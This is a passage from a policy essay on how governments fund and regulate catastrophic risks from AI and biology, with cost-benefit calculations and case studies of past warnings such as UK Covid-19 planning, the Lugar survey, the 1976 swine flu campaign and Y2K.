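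President Trump proposed cuts to NIST and a cut of about $707 million to the main civilian cyber defence agency, but more money for AI and quantum research, according to GovExec's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump's FY27 budget* (2026). Yet his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in July that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources".

CAISI also lacks influence. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head after four days, and in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of AI models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The administration also imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. CAISI seems to have tested the models only days before they went offline, and its results apparently had little effect on a decision the president's advisers were fighting over. The government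 could therefore act forcefully against particular AI systems without a large budget or a new law.

Transformer reports that Britain's institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The official budgets imply a funding ratio closer to eight, at about $1.30 to the pound, so the two ratios probably count different spending. By either ratio, the United States spends much less than Britain on testing the leading models, even though it produces them.

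The European Commission's AI Office has more than 140 staff, including more than 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The office enforces a broad law as well as testing models, so its total staff is a poor measure of concern about catastrophe. Pour Demain, a policy group, judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate in a report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* It recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task.

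### Money for biological threats

The British Budget of October 2026 also included £165 million for AI and biosecurity. HM Treasury plans to spend £100 million of it on a laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats, and £65 million on surveillance and on medical countermeasures against priority pathogens. These measures would help against a natural outbreak as well as an attack, so the spending isn't evidence of which worries ministers more. Most of the benefit would come after a pathogen had begun to spread.

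The US has cut spending in at least one important area of preparedness. In August 2025 its health department began winding down 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., argued that these vaccines did not protect effectively against respiratory infections. Many scientists disagreed and thought the decision would slow the response to a new pandemic. But someone who distrusts mRNA vaccines may still be very worried about pandemics.

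The Biological Weapons Convention has only a small support unit at the United Nations. Toby Ord pointed out in 2020 that the convention's annual budget was $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. In 2022 its member states agreed to a "modestly reinforced" unit, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Welcomes Outcome Document for Biological Weapons Convention's Ninth Review Conference*. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, says the unit still has to seek voluntary contributions for some of its work, such as helping African countries put the convention into practice.

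By contrast, the treaty on chemical weapons has its own organization, whose members adopted a two-year programme and budget in November 2025 (OPCW, 2025). The difference has more to do with verification. Inspectors can count chemical weapons and watch their destruction, but a laboratory that makes vaccines may look much like one that makes weapons, and states have never agreed on how to inspect such laboratories. The number of people each kind of weapon could kill doesn't easily explain the difference, because a contagious pathogen, unlike a chemical, can spread around the world.

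Member states are trying to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. CBW Events' *Picking up pace at the Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that in August 2026 they were making faster progress on a draft report but still had a lot to do before a December deadline. CBW Events also notes that, despite the convention's weaknesses, biological weapons have not spread in the past half-century as many commentators feared. Some governments may conclude that a cheap treaty is enough, but that would be risky if cheaper technology is now removing some of the obstacles that helped the treaty succeed.

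### Rules for AI developers

The EU has the strongest binding powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, get access to their models to evaluate them, and require providers to reduce risks, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

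The EU has also relaxed the same law by postponing its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, until at least December 2027. Lawfare notes that the delay does not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models. According to a European Parliament summary, the amendments also give the AI Office sole responsibility for many systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, and require the Commission to give the office adequate resources.

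U.S. states have gone further than Congress. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. It counts an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people as a catastrophe, a threshold far below that of a global catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties.

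California added two AI laws in 2026 (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). One requires a state agency to designate, by 2028, independent organizations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and the other creates a register of AI auditors by 2029. Neither law requires a "kill switch", unlike an earlier bill that the governor vetoed. The median forecast for AGI among the American security practitioners surveyed in 2026 was 2032, and a quarter of the time until then would pass before the first assessors had to be in place.

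Congress had still not passed a general AI safety law in early December, and the Trump administration has tried to block state AI rules. Kratsios defended this in January by arguing that only the largest companies can afford to comply with a patchwork of state laws (Lima-Strong 2026, *Transcript*). That is a real problem, but it is a better argument for passing a national law than for having no state or national rules.

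Most other federal measures are voluntary. An executive order issued in 2026 lets developers choose whether to give the government early access to new models. By September the White House had outlined its framework for reviewing models to a few companies but had not published the details, so outsiders could not judge how strict the reviews were. LaCasse reports that one non-profit had sued to obtain the details.

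On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The same month, the United States and China agreed to open a channel for AI incidents and to hold regular talks on advanced AI. Such a channel would cost very little and could be valuable in a crisis, so its budget is a poor measure of how seriously either government takes the danger.

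Few official measures deal specifically with AI agents. In February 2026, CAISI started an initiative on standards for them, covering subjects such as security and how an agent proves its identity (Almeida, 2026, *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research*). Standards could help an operator trace which agent did what, but they aren't binding unless a law or contract adopts them. British officials have put at least as much effort into using agents as into governing them. SecurityWeek's *UK Government Rolls Out Agentic AI Defense Plan Alongside Industry Pledge* (2026) quotes the head of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, on a plan to build agentic AI into national cyber defence.

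### Rules for biology

A company that sells synthetic DNA can check whether an order matches a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. In 2024 the US government told researchers with federal grants to buy only from companies that do this screening. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace those rules within 90 days. A condition on grants covers most university scientists, but not people who pay with their own money. British screening guidance, published in October 2024, is voluntary.

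Trump's order also paused federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which makes a pathogen more contagious or deadly, until officials wrote a new policy. He ended such funding altogether in China and other countries whose oversight he considered poor. The order shows that a government can severely restrict one source of catastrophic risk while resisting rules on another. Trump and many of his supporters believe that Covid-19 came from a laboratory, so they already had an example of the danger in mind.

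A ban on funding doesn't stop privately financed experiments, and it may not cover work done on a computer. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology (AIxBio)* recommends extending federal oversight to both. It rates the current risk from combining AI and biology as low but rising, and criticizes the lack of government guidance on which biological risks developers should test for. Without that guidance, developers who want to act responsibly have to decide for themselves what counts as a national security threat.

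Congress created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology to advise it on the whole field. In April 2025 the commission called for at least $15 billion over five years, mainly to keep America ahead of China. That is a large sum compared with CAISI's budget, but most of it would support research and industry, so counting it as biosecurity spending would greatly overstate how much the commission wanted to spend on preventing an engineered pandemic.

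### The cost–benefit argument for spending more

Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023) that ordinary cost–benefit analysis justifies far more spending to prevent catastrophes than governments now provide, even if it counts only the benefits to people alive today. They don't rely on the enormous number of people who might live in the future, as others had, because they think that argument would also require extreme sacrifices from the present generation, which no democracy would accept.

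The method requires a price for reducing the risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life, and American agencies use similar figures when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

Suppose a disaster would kill ten million people, and a government programme would lower its probability by 0.1 percentage points, say from 5% to 4.9%. The programme would save 10,000 lives in expectation (0.001 × 10,000,000). If each life is valued at $10 million, the programme would be worth funding at any cost below $100 billion.

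The answer depends entirely on the assumed reduction, as the next table shows.

| Reduction in the chance of disaster | Expected lives saved | Value at $10 million a life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 100,000 | $1 trillion |
| 0.1 points | 10,000 | $100 billion |
| 0.01 points | 1,000 | $10 billion |
| 0.001 points | 100 | $1 billion |
| 0.0001 points | 10 | $100 million |

On these assumptions, CAISI's $10 million would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of the disaster by one in ten million. Nobody could measure such a small change or show that it had happened, although the low threshold makes the present budget look absurdly small. An advocate and a sceptical budget officer could choose different rows of the table, and no evidence would show which of them was right.

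An official's estimate of the total risk limits how much she can justify spending to reduce it. If she puts the chance of the disaster at 0.01%, even a programme that made it impossible would be worth no more than $10 billion. Someone who puts the chance at 5% could justify spending up to $5 trillion. Disagreements between forecasters therefore affect how much a government could reasonably spend, but even the lower figure is 1,000 times CAISI's budget.

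A programme could also increase the risk. A new biodefence laboratory might have an accident, or strict rules might push AI development to a country with weaker ones. If a programme had a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected reduction would be 0.02 points, and its value would fall from $100 billion to $20 billion.

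For biology, forecasters have estimated how much some safeguards would help. Biosecurity experts thought that if AI helped many amateurs make a virus, safeguards on AI models and screening of DNA orders would cut the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic from 1.25% to 0.4%. At 100,000 deaths or more in each epidemic, that would save at least 850 expected lives a year, worth $8.5 billion. Outside that scenario, the median estimate of the yearly risk was 0.3%. Even perfect safeguards would then save about 300 expected lives a year if each epidemic killed 100,000 people, a benefit worth $3 billion, which is probably still much more than screening orders costs.

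### How fragile such calculations are

*The Black Hole Case* (2009) examines the American judge Richard Posner's cost-benefit analysis of RHIC, a particle collider thought to have a tiny chance of destroying the Earth. Posner valued each life at $50,000, which put the cost of killing everyone then alive at $300 trillion, and he doubled this to account for future people. He calculated that the collider would do $100 million more harm than good.

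Posner's estimate of the cost of extinction would have been 200 times as high if he had valued each life at $10 million. He derived his lower figure from what people pay to avoid very unlikely dangers, and he admitted that the benefits of a particle collider were "difficult, maybe impossible" to determine. His conclusion depended on several uncertain numbers like these, so his precise result was unreliable. The same caution applies to the $100 billion in the hypothetical case.

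*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) rejects cost-benefit analysis for the worst outcomes. It treats a permanent and total loss as infinite, so that any chance of it outweighs every possible benefit. But this would make it impossible to choose between precautions, because lowering the risk by one in a billion would be worth as much as lowering it by half. The argument also doesn't apply to a disaster that kills ten million people, since humanity would recover.

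*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* points out that a cost–benefit analysis might show that a risk is worth taking, but it can't show that the risk is negligible. So an official who refuses to fund a programme because it costs too much is not necessarily saying that the danger is small.

### Why a worried government might spend little

Obernolte's withdrawn amendment illustrates how uncertainty about the remedy can hold down spending. He said the July breach of Hugging Face underscored how urgent CAISI's work was, and he thought the centre needed ten times its budget, but he would not commit to a figure. Officials who don't know what would prevent a loss of control may reasonably hesitate to fund preventive measures. They have less reason to hesitate over research, since its purpose is to find out what would work.

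CAISI would also struggle to spend a sudden budget increase well. Kratsios told the House that the experts it needs can easily earn more at private companies. A larger budget would let it pay some of them more, but finding people who can test the most advanced models and are willing to work in government would take time.

Governments also have an incentive to let others pay. If the disaster in the hypothetical case killed people in proportion to each country's population, about 4% of the victims would be American and 0.8% British. A programme worth $100 billion to the world would be worth about $4 billion to the United States and $800 million to Britain. A British government that cared only about its own citizens would refuse to pay $2 billion for it, even if it accepted the 5% estimate.

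Extinction is different because it would kill everyone in every country. Lowering its probability by 0.1 percentage points would save about 340,000 American lives in expectation, worth $3.4 trillion, without counting foreigners or future generations. A government that thinks extinction is at all likely therefore has a strong selfish reason to act, but it would still prefer another country to pay.

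Something like this may already be happening in AI testing. Transformer reports that the safety documents for some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. Americans benefit from this work without paying for it. But there is little sign that Congress kept CAISI small because it was relying on Britain. The United States also has less reason than most countries to depend on a foreign tester, because it hosts the developers.

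Companies also pay for much of the work. OpenAI and Anthropic promised Britain's new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, more than the government's £165 million for the whole initiative. The credits probably cost the companies much less than their stated value, and the laboratory can spend them only on the companies' own products. Developers also test their own models, but they have an obvious interest in the results. Public testers are useful mainly because they don't share that interest, which a government might overlook if it thinks company testing reduces the need for public money.

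A programme can pass a cost–benefit test and still not be the best use of the money. Suppose the programme that saves 10,000 expected lives costs $20 billion, or $2 million per life. If a treasury could save lives for $1 million each by improving hospitals or roads, the same $20 billion would save 20,000. Officials could choose the hospitals or roads without thinking the disaster unlikely. However, governments approve many safety rules that cost more than $2 million per life saved, so competing needs can't justify neglecting every programme of this kind.

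Spending can also be high for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. TechTarget argues that governments give most attention to AI risks that fit existing security work, such as cyber attacks. These risks have an obvious department in charge and recent victims. Much of Britain's new money goes to risks of this kind, so adding it all up could easily make ministers seem more worried about mass death than they are.

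Changes in a budget are slightly better evidence of what policymakers believe than its size, because many of these obstacles stay the same from year to year. Within twelve months, Britain went from planning a small cut for its institute to adding £120 million, and AI systems broke into real organizations during that time. Ministers very probably came to take the danger more seriously, although they may also have wanted to reassure a worried public. CAISI's budget stayed at $10 million for three years while AI improved enormously, which probably reflects how Congress makes budgets more than any belief its members held throughout.

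Cheap precautions are a better test of whether a government takes catastrophic risk seriously than large programmes, because cost and competing needs are poor excuses for neglecting them. Examples include requiring DNA orders to be screened and publishing CAISI's assessments of AI models. Opponents may have other objections, including commercial secrecy and a dislike of regulation, but they would have to think the danger quite small for those to outweigh it.

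## Past warnings of catastrophe and how they turned out

Enough time has passed to judge some older warnings of catastrophe. British officials heard several such warnings before Covid-19 and did too little about them. American experts who feared terrorist attacks with weapons of mass destruction seem to have been too pessimistic. In 1976, the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an influenza pandemic that never came.

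### British planning before Covid-19

British officials saw a pandemic as a real possibility before Covid-19. In the 2017 public risk register, they put pandemic influenza among the country's gravest dangers and expected it to kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people. By June 2023, Covid-19 had killed more than 225,000 people in the UK, well within that range.

But the same register had a separate entry for other new infectious diseases, with a toll of at most 100 deaths. Baroness Hallett, the former judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, examined this split in its first report, *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024), and concluded that Britain "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Before Covid-19, officials used two scenarios for human infectious disease, an influenza pandemic and a fairly small outbreak of something deadlier. They had no scenario for a virus that wasn't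 influenza but spread as widely.

The officials had good reasons to concentrate on influenza. According to estimates in Hallett's report, influenza pandemics since 1918 had killed about 54 million people, while the SARS and MERS coronaviruses had together killed fewer than 2,000. She says influenza is still the biggest predictable threat of this kind, but objects that the focus on it crowded out almost everything else. The "Russian flu" that began in 1889 and killed about a million people may have been a coronavirus, which would make it an early sign that coronaviruses could also cause deadly pandemics.

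Officials made a more damaging mistake by planning for the effects of a disease instead of ways to stop it spreading. They treated the deaths in their scenario as inevitable and gave little thought to a testing and tracing system they could expand in an emergency. Such a system might have helped against severe influenza too.

Officials had also rehearsed for an outbreak of MERS in England, in Exercise Alice in February 2016. They asked then for a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation for people who had been near a patient. That October they rehearsed for an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, and concluded that Britain's plans and capability were "not sufficient" for a severe pandemic. Hallett found that governments learned too little from such exercises.

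In Northern Ireland, the health department warned in its 2018/19 risk register that health and care services might be unable to respond to an emergency because of "inadequate planning and preparedness". Officials had seen the danger, but the inquiry heard that the department lacked the resources to do enough about it. The Welsh government, by contrast, rated its ability to limit the harm from a pandemic as improving. Its most senior civil servant later admitted that the ratings had probably given false comfort.

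Hallett also blames "groupthink", in which a close group settles on a shared view and stops questioning it. She says ministers heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and did not challenge it enough, and advisers were not free enough to dissent. She wants red teams of outsiders to challenge the government's plans regularly. Civil Service World notes that former prime minister David Cameron and two of his senior ministers had mentioned groupthink as part of the problem, but other senior figures had not.

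Groupthink is a convenient explanation for politicians who were in charge at the time because it spreads the blame. It is also hard to distinguish from ordinary agreement among people who have seen the same evidence, and the evidence did favour influenza. The history of the government's only pandemic strategy is better support for Hallett's view. The strategy dated from 2011, and the government virtually abandoned it as soon as a real pandemic arrived, which suggests that nobody had tested it rigorously.

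On this evidence, British officials were roughly right about how likely and how deadly a pandemic might be, but badly wrong about how prepared they were. Hallett reports that in 2019 many people in Britain and abroad believed the country was among the best prepared in the world.

### The countries that ranked highest

The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, supported that belief. NTI (the non-profit that later ran the Munich pandemic exercises), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first and Britain second. The index also warned that no country was fully prepared, but the ranking was easier to cite. In February 2020, President Trump held up the ranking at a press conference as evidence that America was ready.

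Whether the index failed depends on when deaths are counted. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* found a weak correlation of 0.31 between scores and deaths per million people up to July 2020, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths. In *The Global Health Security Index* (2022), Goldschmidt found a correlation of 0.52 among major EU countries and Britain early in the pandemic. It had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, so countries with higher scores now tended to have fewer deaths.

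A later study, *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, compared countries by excess mortality, the number of deaths above the normal level. Countries with higher scores on the index had lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but there was little relationship from 2022 to 2024. The link also weakened when the researchers compared rich countries only with other rich countries, and emerging economies only with each other. The index may therefore have partly measured wealth.

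The early results probably looked so bad because the virus reached rich, well-connected countries first, and those countries tested more people and recorded more of their deaths. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, most published tests concluded the index had failed. Many researchers had judged it before the pandemic was over. Even the correlation of −0.55 means the scores accounted for only about 30% of the variation in death rates between the European countries, so a minister would still have been wrong to treat second place as proof of safety.

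### Lugar's experts on weapons of mass destruction

Richard Lugar, the Republican chairman of the US Senate's foreign relations committee, surveyed experts in late 2004 and early 2005 about attacks with weapons of mass destruction. As Lugar (2005) explains in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, he wrote to 132 people whose opinions he valued, and 85 replied. He excluded serving administration officials, but the group included two former defence secretaries and a former head of the CIA. It was a survey of policy elites, much like the 2026 survey of security practitioners.

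Lugar asked for the probability of "an attack involving a nuclear explosion occurring somewhere in the world". He also asked about "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities", and used almost the same words for a chemical attack. His fourth question was about a major part of a city being affected by a "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactive material.

| Type of attack | Five years, median | Five years, average | Ten years, median | Ten years, average |
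|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 10% | 16.4% | 20% | 29.2% |
| Biological | 10% | 19.7% | 20% | 32.6% |
| Chemical | 15% | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% |
| Radiological | 25% | 27.1% | 40% | 39.8% |

Lugar put the combined risk of any such attack at up to 50% over five years and 70% over ten. He did not explain these figures, and he warned that one can't simply multiply the separate risks because they aren't independent. Multiplying the medians as if the risks were independent gives 48% and 67%, so he may have calculated his figures in roughly that way.

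*Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) reports that none of the attacks had happened by 2024. This is less clear for chemical attacks than for the others. Insurgents in Iraq blew up trucks carrying chlorine in 2007, though the explosions killed more people than the gas. A nerve agent killed hundreds of people near Damascus in 2013, but Lugar had asked about attacks by terrorists, and most governments that investigated blamed the Syrian state.

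The averages are higher than the medians partly because some experts gave extreme answers. Four were certain that a nuclear attack would happen within ten years. Booker and colleagues found that about 12% of answers on attacks fell between 50% and 59%, roughly three times as many as in either neighboring range. Some people probably wrote 50% because they had no idea, which would have pushed the averages up further.

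Lugar said that his survey was not a scientific poll, but later writers often ignored this caveat. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cited the survey, and only 14 explicitly criticized its methods or results. In December 2009, when the five-year forecast period was almost over and no attack had occurred, one of the respondents reviewed the forecasts for Arms Control Wonk in *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (2009).

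The questions about new nuclear powers are a better test of the group. The median expert expected two more countries to acquire nuclear weapons within five years, four within ten and six within 20. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, and no other country is known to have acquired nuclear weapons since. The five-year forecast was close, but the longer ones were much too high. Only three of the 63 experts who made a 20-year forecast expected fewer than two new nuclear states.

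If countries acquired nuclear weapons independently of one another, at an average rate of six in 20 years, the chance of seeing one or none in that time would be below 2%. The real chance was higher because countries influence each other. One country's bomb could have led several others to build their own, or a strong treaty could have held them all back. Still, the small number of new nuclear states is much stronger evidence that the experts were too pessimistic than the absence of attacks is.

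### The commission that expected an attack by 2013

In December 2008, the WMD Commission, which Congress had created, warned that unless the world acted "decisively and with great urgency", there was a better-than-even chance that terrorists would attack some country with a weapon of mass destruction before 2014. It thought a biological weapon was more likely than a nuclear one. *Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism* (2010), the commission's report card on the government's progress, records that Mike McConnell, then the director of national intelligence, publicly endorsed the forecast within a month, so at least one very senior official took the danger seriously.

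The commissioners had four reasons for judging an attack more likely than not within five years: terrorists were trying to get such weapons, the weapons suited their methods, al-Qaeda had the necessary reach and organization, and the materials and knowledge were spreading. All four could be true without making an attack that likely. The Cato Institute complained at the time, in *Predicting Alarmism*, that the commission never explained how it had reached its conclusion.

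Henry Sokolski, one of the commissioners, also criticized the forecast. He told the Arms Control Association, for *WMD Commission Issues Findings*, that it depended on a government estimate that would count a single letter bomb that killed one or several people as an attack. The forecast came close to being right by that loose standard, because in April 2013 somebody mailed letters containing the poison ricin to President Obama and a senator, although nobody died. But most readers in 2008 must have imagined something far worse. In 2010 the commission itself warned of an attack that would "fundamentally change the character of life for the world's democracies".

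The commission can't easily claim that its warning prevented the attack, because in January 2010 it said the risk had kept growing and gave the government an F for its ability to respond rapidly to a biological attack. It did see progress on nuclear security. Over the next few years, Al-Qaeda lost its leader and much of its strength, which may have lowered the risk in a way the commission could not have foreseen.

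Jane Harman, a Democrat who chaired a House subcommittee on terrorism risk, did not accept the warning and said it was time to "retire the fear card". The commission's advice was better than its forecast. It asked for quicker detection and diagnosis of disease and larger supplies of vaccines and medicines, and noted that faster vaccine production would also help against natural outbreaks. In early 2020, faulty test kits prevented American officials from tracking how far Covid-19 had spread. A policymaker who dismissed the whole report as alarmist would have rejected measures that a natural pandemic later justified.

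### What two quiet decades prove

Two decades without attacks are weak evidence that the experts' probabilities were far too high. Reaching 2050 without an AI catastrophe would likewise be weak evidence that forecasts of AI risk were too high.

Suppose one forecaster gives an attack a 10% chance per decade, another gives it 2%, and two decades pass without one. The probability of that outcome was 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9) under the first forecast and 0.96 (0.98 × 0.98) under the second, so the evidence favours the lower forecast by only about 1.2 to 1. Someone who initially thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right should now give the lower one a 54% chance. It would take about 270 years without an attack for the evidence to favour it by ten to one.

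A single attack would have been much stronger evidence. The chance of at least one attack in two decades is 19% on the first forecast and 4% on the second, so an attack would have favoured the higher forecast by almost five to one.

The next table shows the same calculation for some of Lugar's ten-year figures, assuming the risk stayed the same in the second decade.

| Chance per decade | Chance of two quiet decades | Evidence for a 2% forecast over this one |
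|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 1.2 to 1 |
| 20% (median for a nuclear or biological attack) | 64% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 40% (median for a dirty bomb) | 36% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 70% (Lugar's figure for any attack) | 9% | 11 to 1 |

The years without an attack are therefore strong evidence against Lugar's combined figure, if the risk did not fall after 2015, but very weak evidence against the median forecast of a nuclear attack. When Booker and colleagues used the full range of the experts' answers, the lack of attacks lowered the average ten-year forecast for a nuclear attack only from 29.2% to 23.2%. They offer this as an illustration because they don't trust the survey enough to rely on the result.

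They nevertheless call the experts poor predictors, and suggest that most should have given answers below 10%. That is too harsh for any single type of attack, since an event with a 20% chance fails to happen four times out of five. The 2008 commission put the chance of an attack by the end of 2013 at 50% or more. No attack happened, an outcome at least twice as likely under a forecast of near-zero risk as under the commission's. That is a reason to trust the commission less, but it is far from proof that the danger was negligible.

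### Swine flu in 1976

In early 1976, an influenza virus similar to the 1918 virus spread among soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey. One died, and blood tests suggested that about 230 had caught it. David Sencer, the head of the Centers for Disease Control, wrote of a "strong possibility" of a wider epidemic. The health secretary, David Mathews, then made a stronger claim in a letter to the White House budget office, citing a projection that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". In March, President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country.

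The virus never spread beyond Fort Dix. Vaccination began in October and stopped in December, after reports that some recipients had developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Later studies put the added risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 cases among 40 million.

Acting on a warning that turns out to be false can still be a good decision. Even if the chance of an epidemic that would kill a million people was 2%, the expected toll was 20,000 deaths. A programme that prevented a tenth of those would have saved 2,000 lives in expectation. Most people would accept 400 cases of a disorder from which most patients recover in exchange for that.

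The stronger criticism is that Ford's advisers decided too much at once. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the episode for the next administration in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), argued that officials had to order vaccine in March but didn't have to commit to injecting everybody. Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the government's advisory committee, wanted to make the vaccine and store it until the virus appeared elsewhere. Others feared that influenza would spread faster than doctors could vaccinate.

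The officials also failed to agree in advance what evidence would change their minds. The southern hemisphere's winter passed without an outbreak, which should have lowered everyone's estimate of the risk, but the campaign went ahead. An "if-then" commitment of the kind some people now propose for AI might have helped. Officials would have stored the vaccine by default and started vaccinating only if there was an outbreak elsewhere.

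### The year 2000 problem

Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Some people expected power cuts and failures in banking and air traffic control. The economist Edward Yardeni put the chance of a severe global recession at 70%. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on checks and repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The Pentagon lost information from some spy satellites for several hours. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated women's ages and gave more than 150 of them a wrong estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

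People still disagree about whether the Y2K repairs prevented a disaster. The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that most of the money was wasted, because countries and small businesses that had done little also had few problems and could have fixed faults as they appeared. Defenders of the repairs reply that those countries depended less on computers and benefited from software others had already corrected. Engineers did find many real faults through testing, but that doesn't show the faults would have caused a general collapse.

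The quiet New Year doesn't settle whether the danger was serious. If it was, and the repairs had a 90% chance of dealing with it, a quiet New Year was 90% likely, compared with nearly 100% if there had never been much danger. That favours the sceptics by only 1.1 to 1. Quiggin's examples are stronger evidence than the lack of a disaster because they compare organizations that made repairs with similar ones that didn't. But the organizations that skipped the repairs may have done so because they had less to lose.

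### Officials' record, and the limits of hindsight

Officials erred in both directions in these cases. Mathews overestimated the danger when he warned of a million deaths, as did McConnell when he endorsed the 2013 forecast. Britain, however, was underprepared for Covid-19, which it faced with a nine-year-old strategy for a different disease. British officials' worst mistake was to misjudge their own defences, and a survey of their views on only the probability of a pandemic would not have revealed it.

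A count of famous cases also cannot show whether officials more often ignore real dangers or act on false alarms. People remember a warning if a disaster followed or if it proved to be an expensive false alarm. They tend to forget warnings that officials rightly dismissed and those that led to cheap, unnoticed repairs.

A fairer test would follow every risk that officials rated in a given past year. Britain's risk registers would allow this for floods, power cuts and other fairly common emergencies. If events rated 5–25% likely happened about that often, officials would deserve some trust on probabilities. The test would reveal much less about the rarest dangers, because even 50 independent risks, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance, would produce no disaster about 95% of the time.

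Hindsight makes past warnings look clearer than they were. Hallett's team found more than 18,000 relevant documents, and anyone who searches them after Covid-19 knows which ones to look for. An official who read the Exercise Alice report in 2016 would also have had to deal with warnings about influenza, terrorism and flooding. The Northern Irish health department's warning covered "any emergency", so it would have seemed just as far-sighted after a different emergency, such as a chemical spill.

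Earlier pandemics also gave officials at least a rough idea of how often events like Covid-19 and swine flu happen, but runaway AI and engineered pandemics have no precedents. The record is least useful for judging the risk of extinction, because people can only look back on a past in which it hasn't happened.

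## Why governments might neglect rare disasters, or exaggerate them

The historical record can't show whether governments more often neglect rare disasters or exaggerate them, so several scholars have reasoned from incentives and psychology. Some conclude that governments will neglect such disasters even when the people in charge are sensible, and others expect governments to exaggerate them.

### Short terms and small probabilities

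Richard Posner, the judge who estimated the risk from the RHIC collider, summarized his 2004 book *Catastrophe* in *Coping with Catastrophic Risks*, published by Project Syndicate a year after the Indian Ocean tsunami. Posner argues that a once-a-century disaster has only about a 4% chance of happening in a four-year term, so a politician who ignores it will probably escape blame. Officials are also busy and tend to ignore any risk below some threshold, and most people dismiss very small probabilities. He concludes that governments will skip precautions that cost much less than the losses they would prevent. A tsunami that kills 250,000 people once a century kills an average of 2,500 a year, and he thought warning systems could have saved many of the victims cheaply.

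*Public policy towards catastrophe* (Posner, 2008) compares the tsunami with the 2005 flooding of New Orleans. Army engineers had put the yearly chance of that flood at 0.33%, which comes to almost 10% over thirty years but only 1.3% over one presidential term.

In *Thinking about the indeterminate*, his review of Posner's book for Issues in Science and Technology, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asks how anyone can know that governments do too little about a risk of unknown size. Posner's partial answer was to work backwards from budgets. A government that spends $1 million a year to avoid a $1 trillion loss acts as if the yearly chance of that loss were one in a million. *The Big One* (Parson, 2007) goes through his calculation for an asteroid two kilometres wide. Posner assumed that it would kill 1.5 billion people, valued each life at $2 million and found that about $4 million a year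 was spent on the danger. That spending implied a yearly chance of about one in 800 million, while the estimated chance was one in 250,000.

The method is flawed, Parson explains, because it ignores what the money can achieve. If nothing could stop an asteroid, the right amount to spend on stopping one would be zero, however likely the impact. More generally, suppose each 1% increase in spending lowers the probability by *a*%. The best budget is then *a* times the probability times the loss, and Posner's rule is right only if *a* equals 1. If *a* were 0.1, a government that spent the right amount would seem, by Posner's rule, to underestimate the risk tenfold. Astronomers can estimate the probability of an impact by counting asteroids and craters, but for runaway AI or an engineered pathogen, both the probability and *a* are guesses.

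Posner's argument about short terms of office probably fits biology better than AI. The biosecurity experts' estimate of 0.3% a year implies about a 1.2% chance of a large human-caused epidemic in a four-year term. But the American security practitioners surveyed in 2026 expected AGI by 2032, when many of today's politicians will still be in office. Bioterrorism was one of the four risks Posner examined in detail, but he set superintelligent machines aside because he thought they would need decades of scientific progress.

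### Disasters without a precedent

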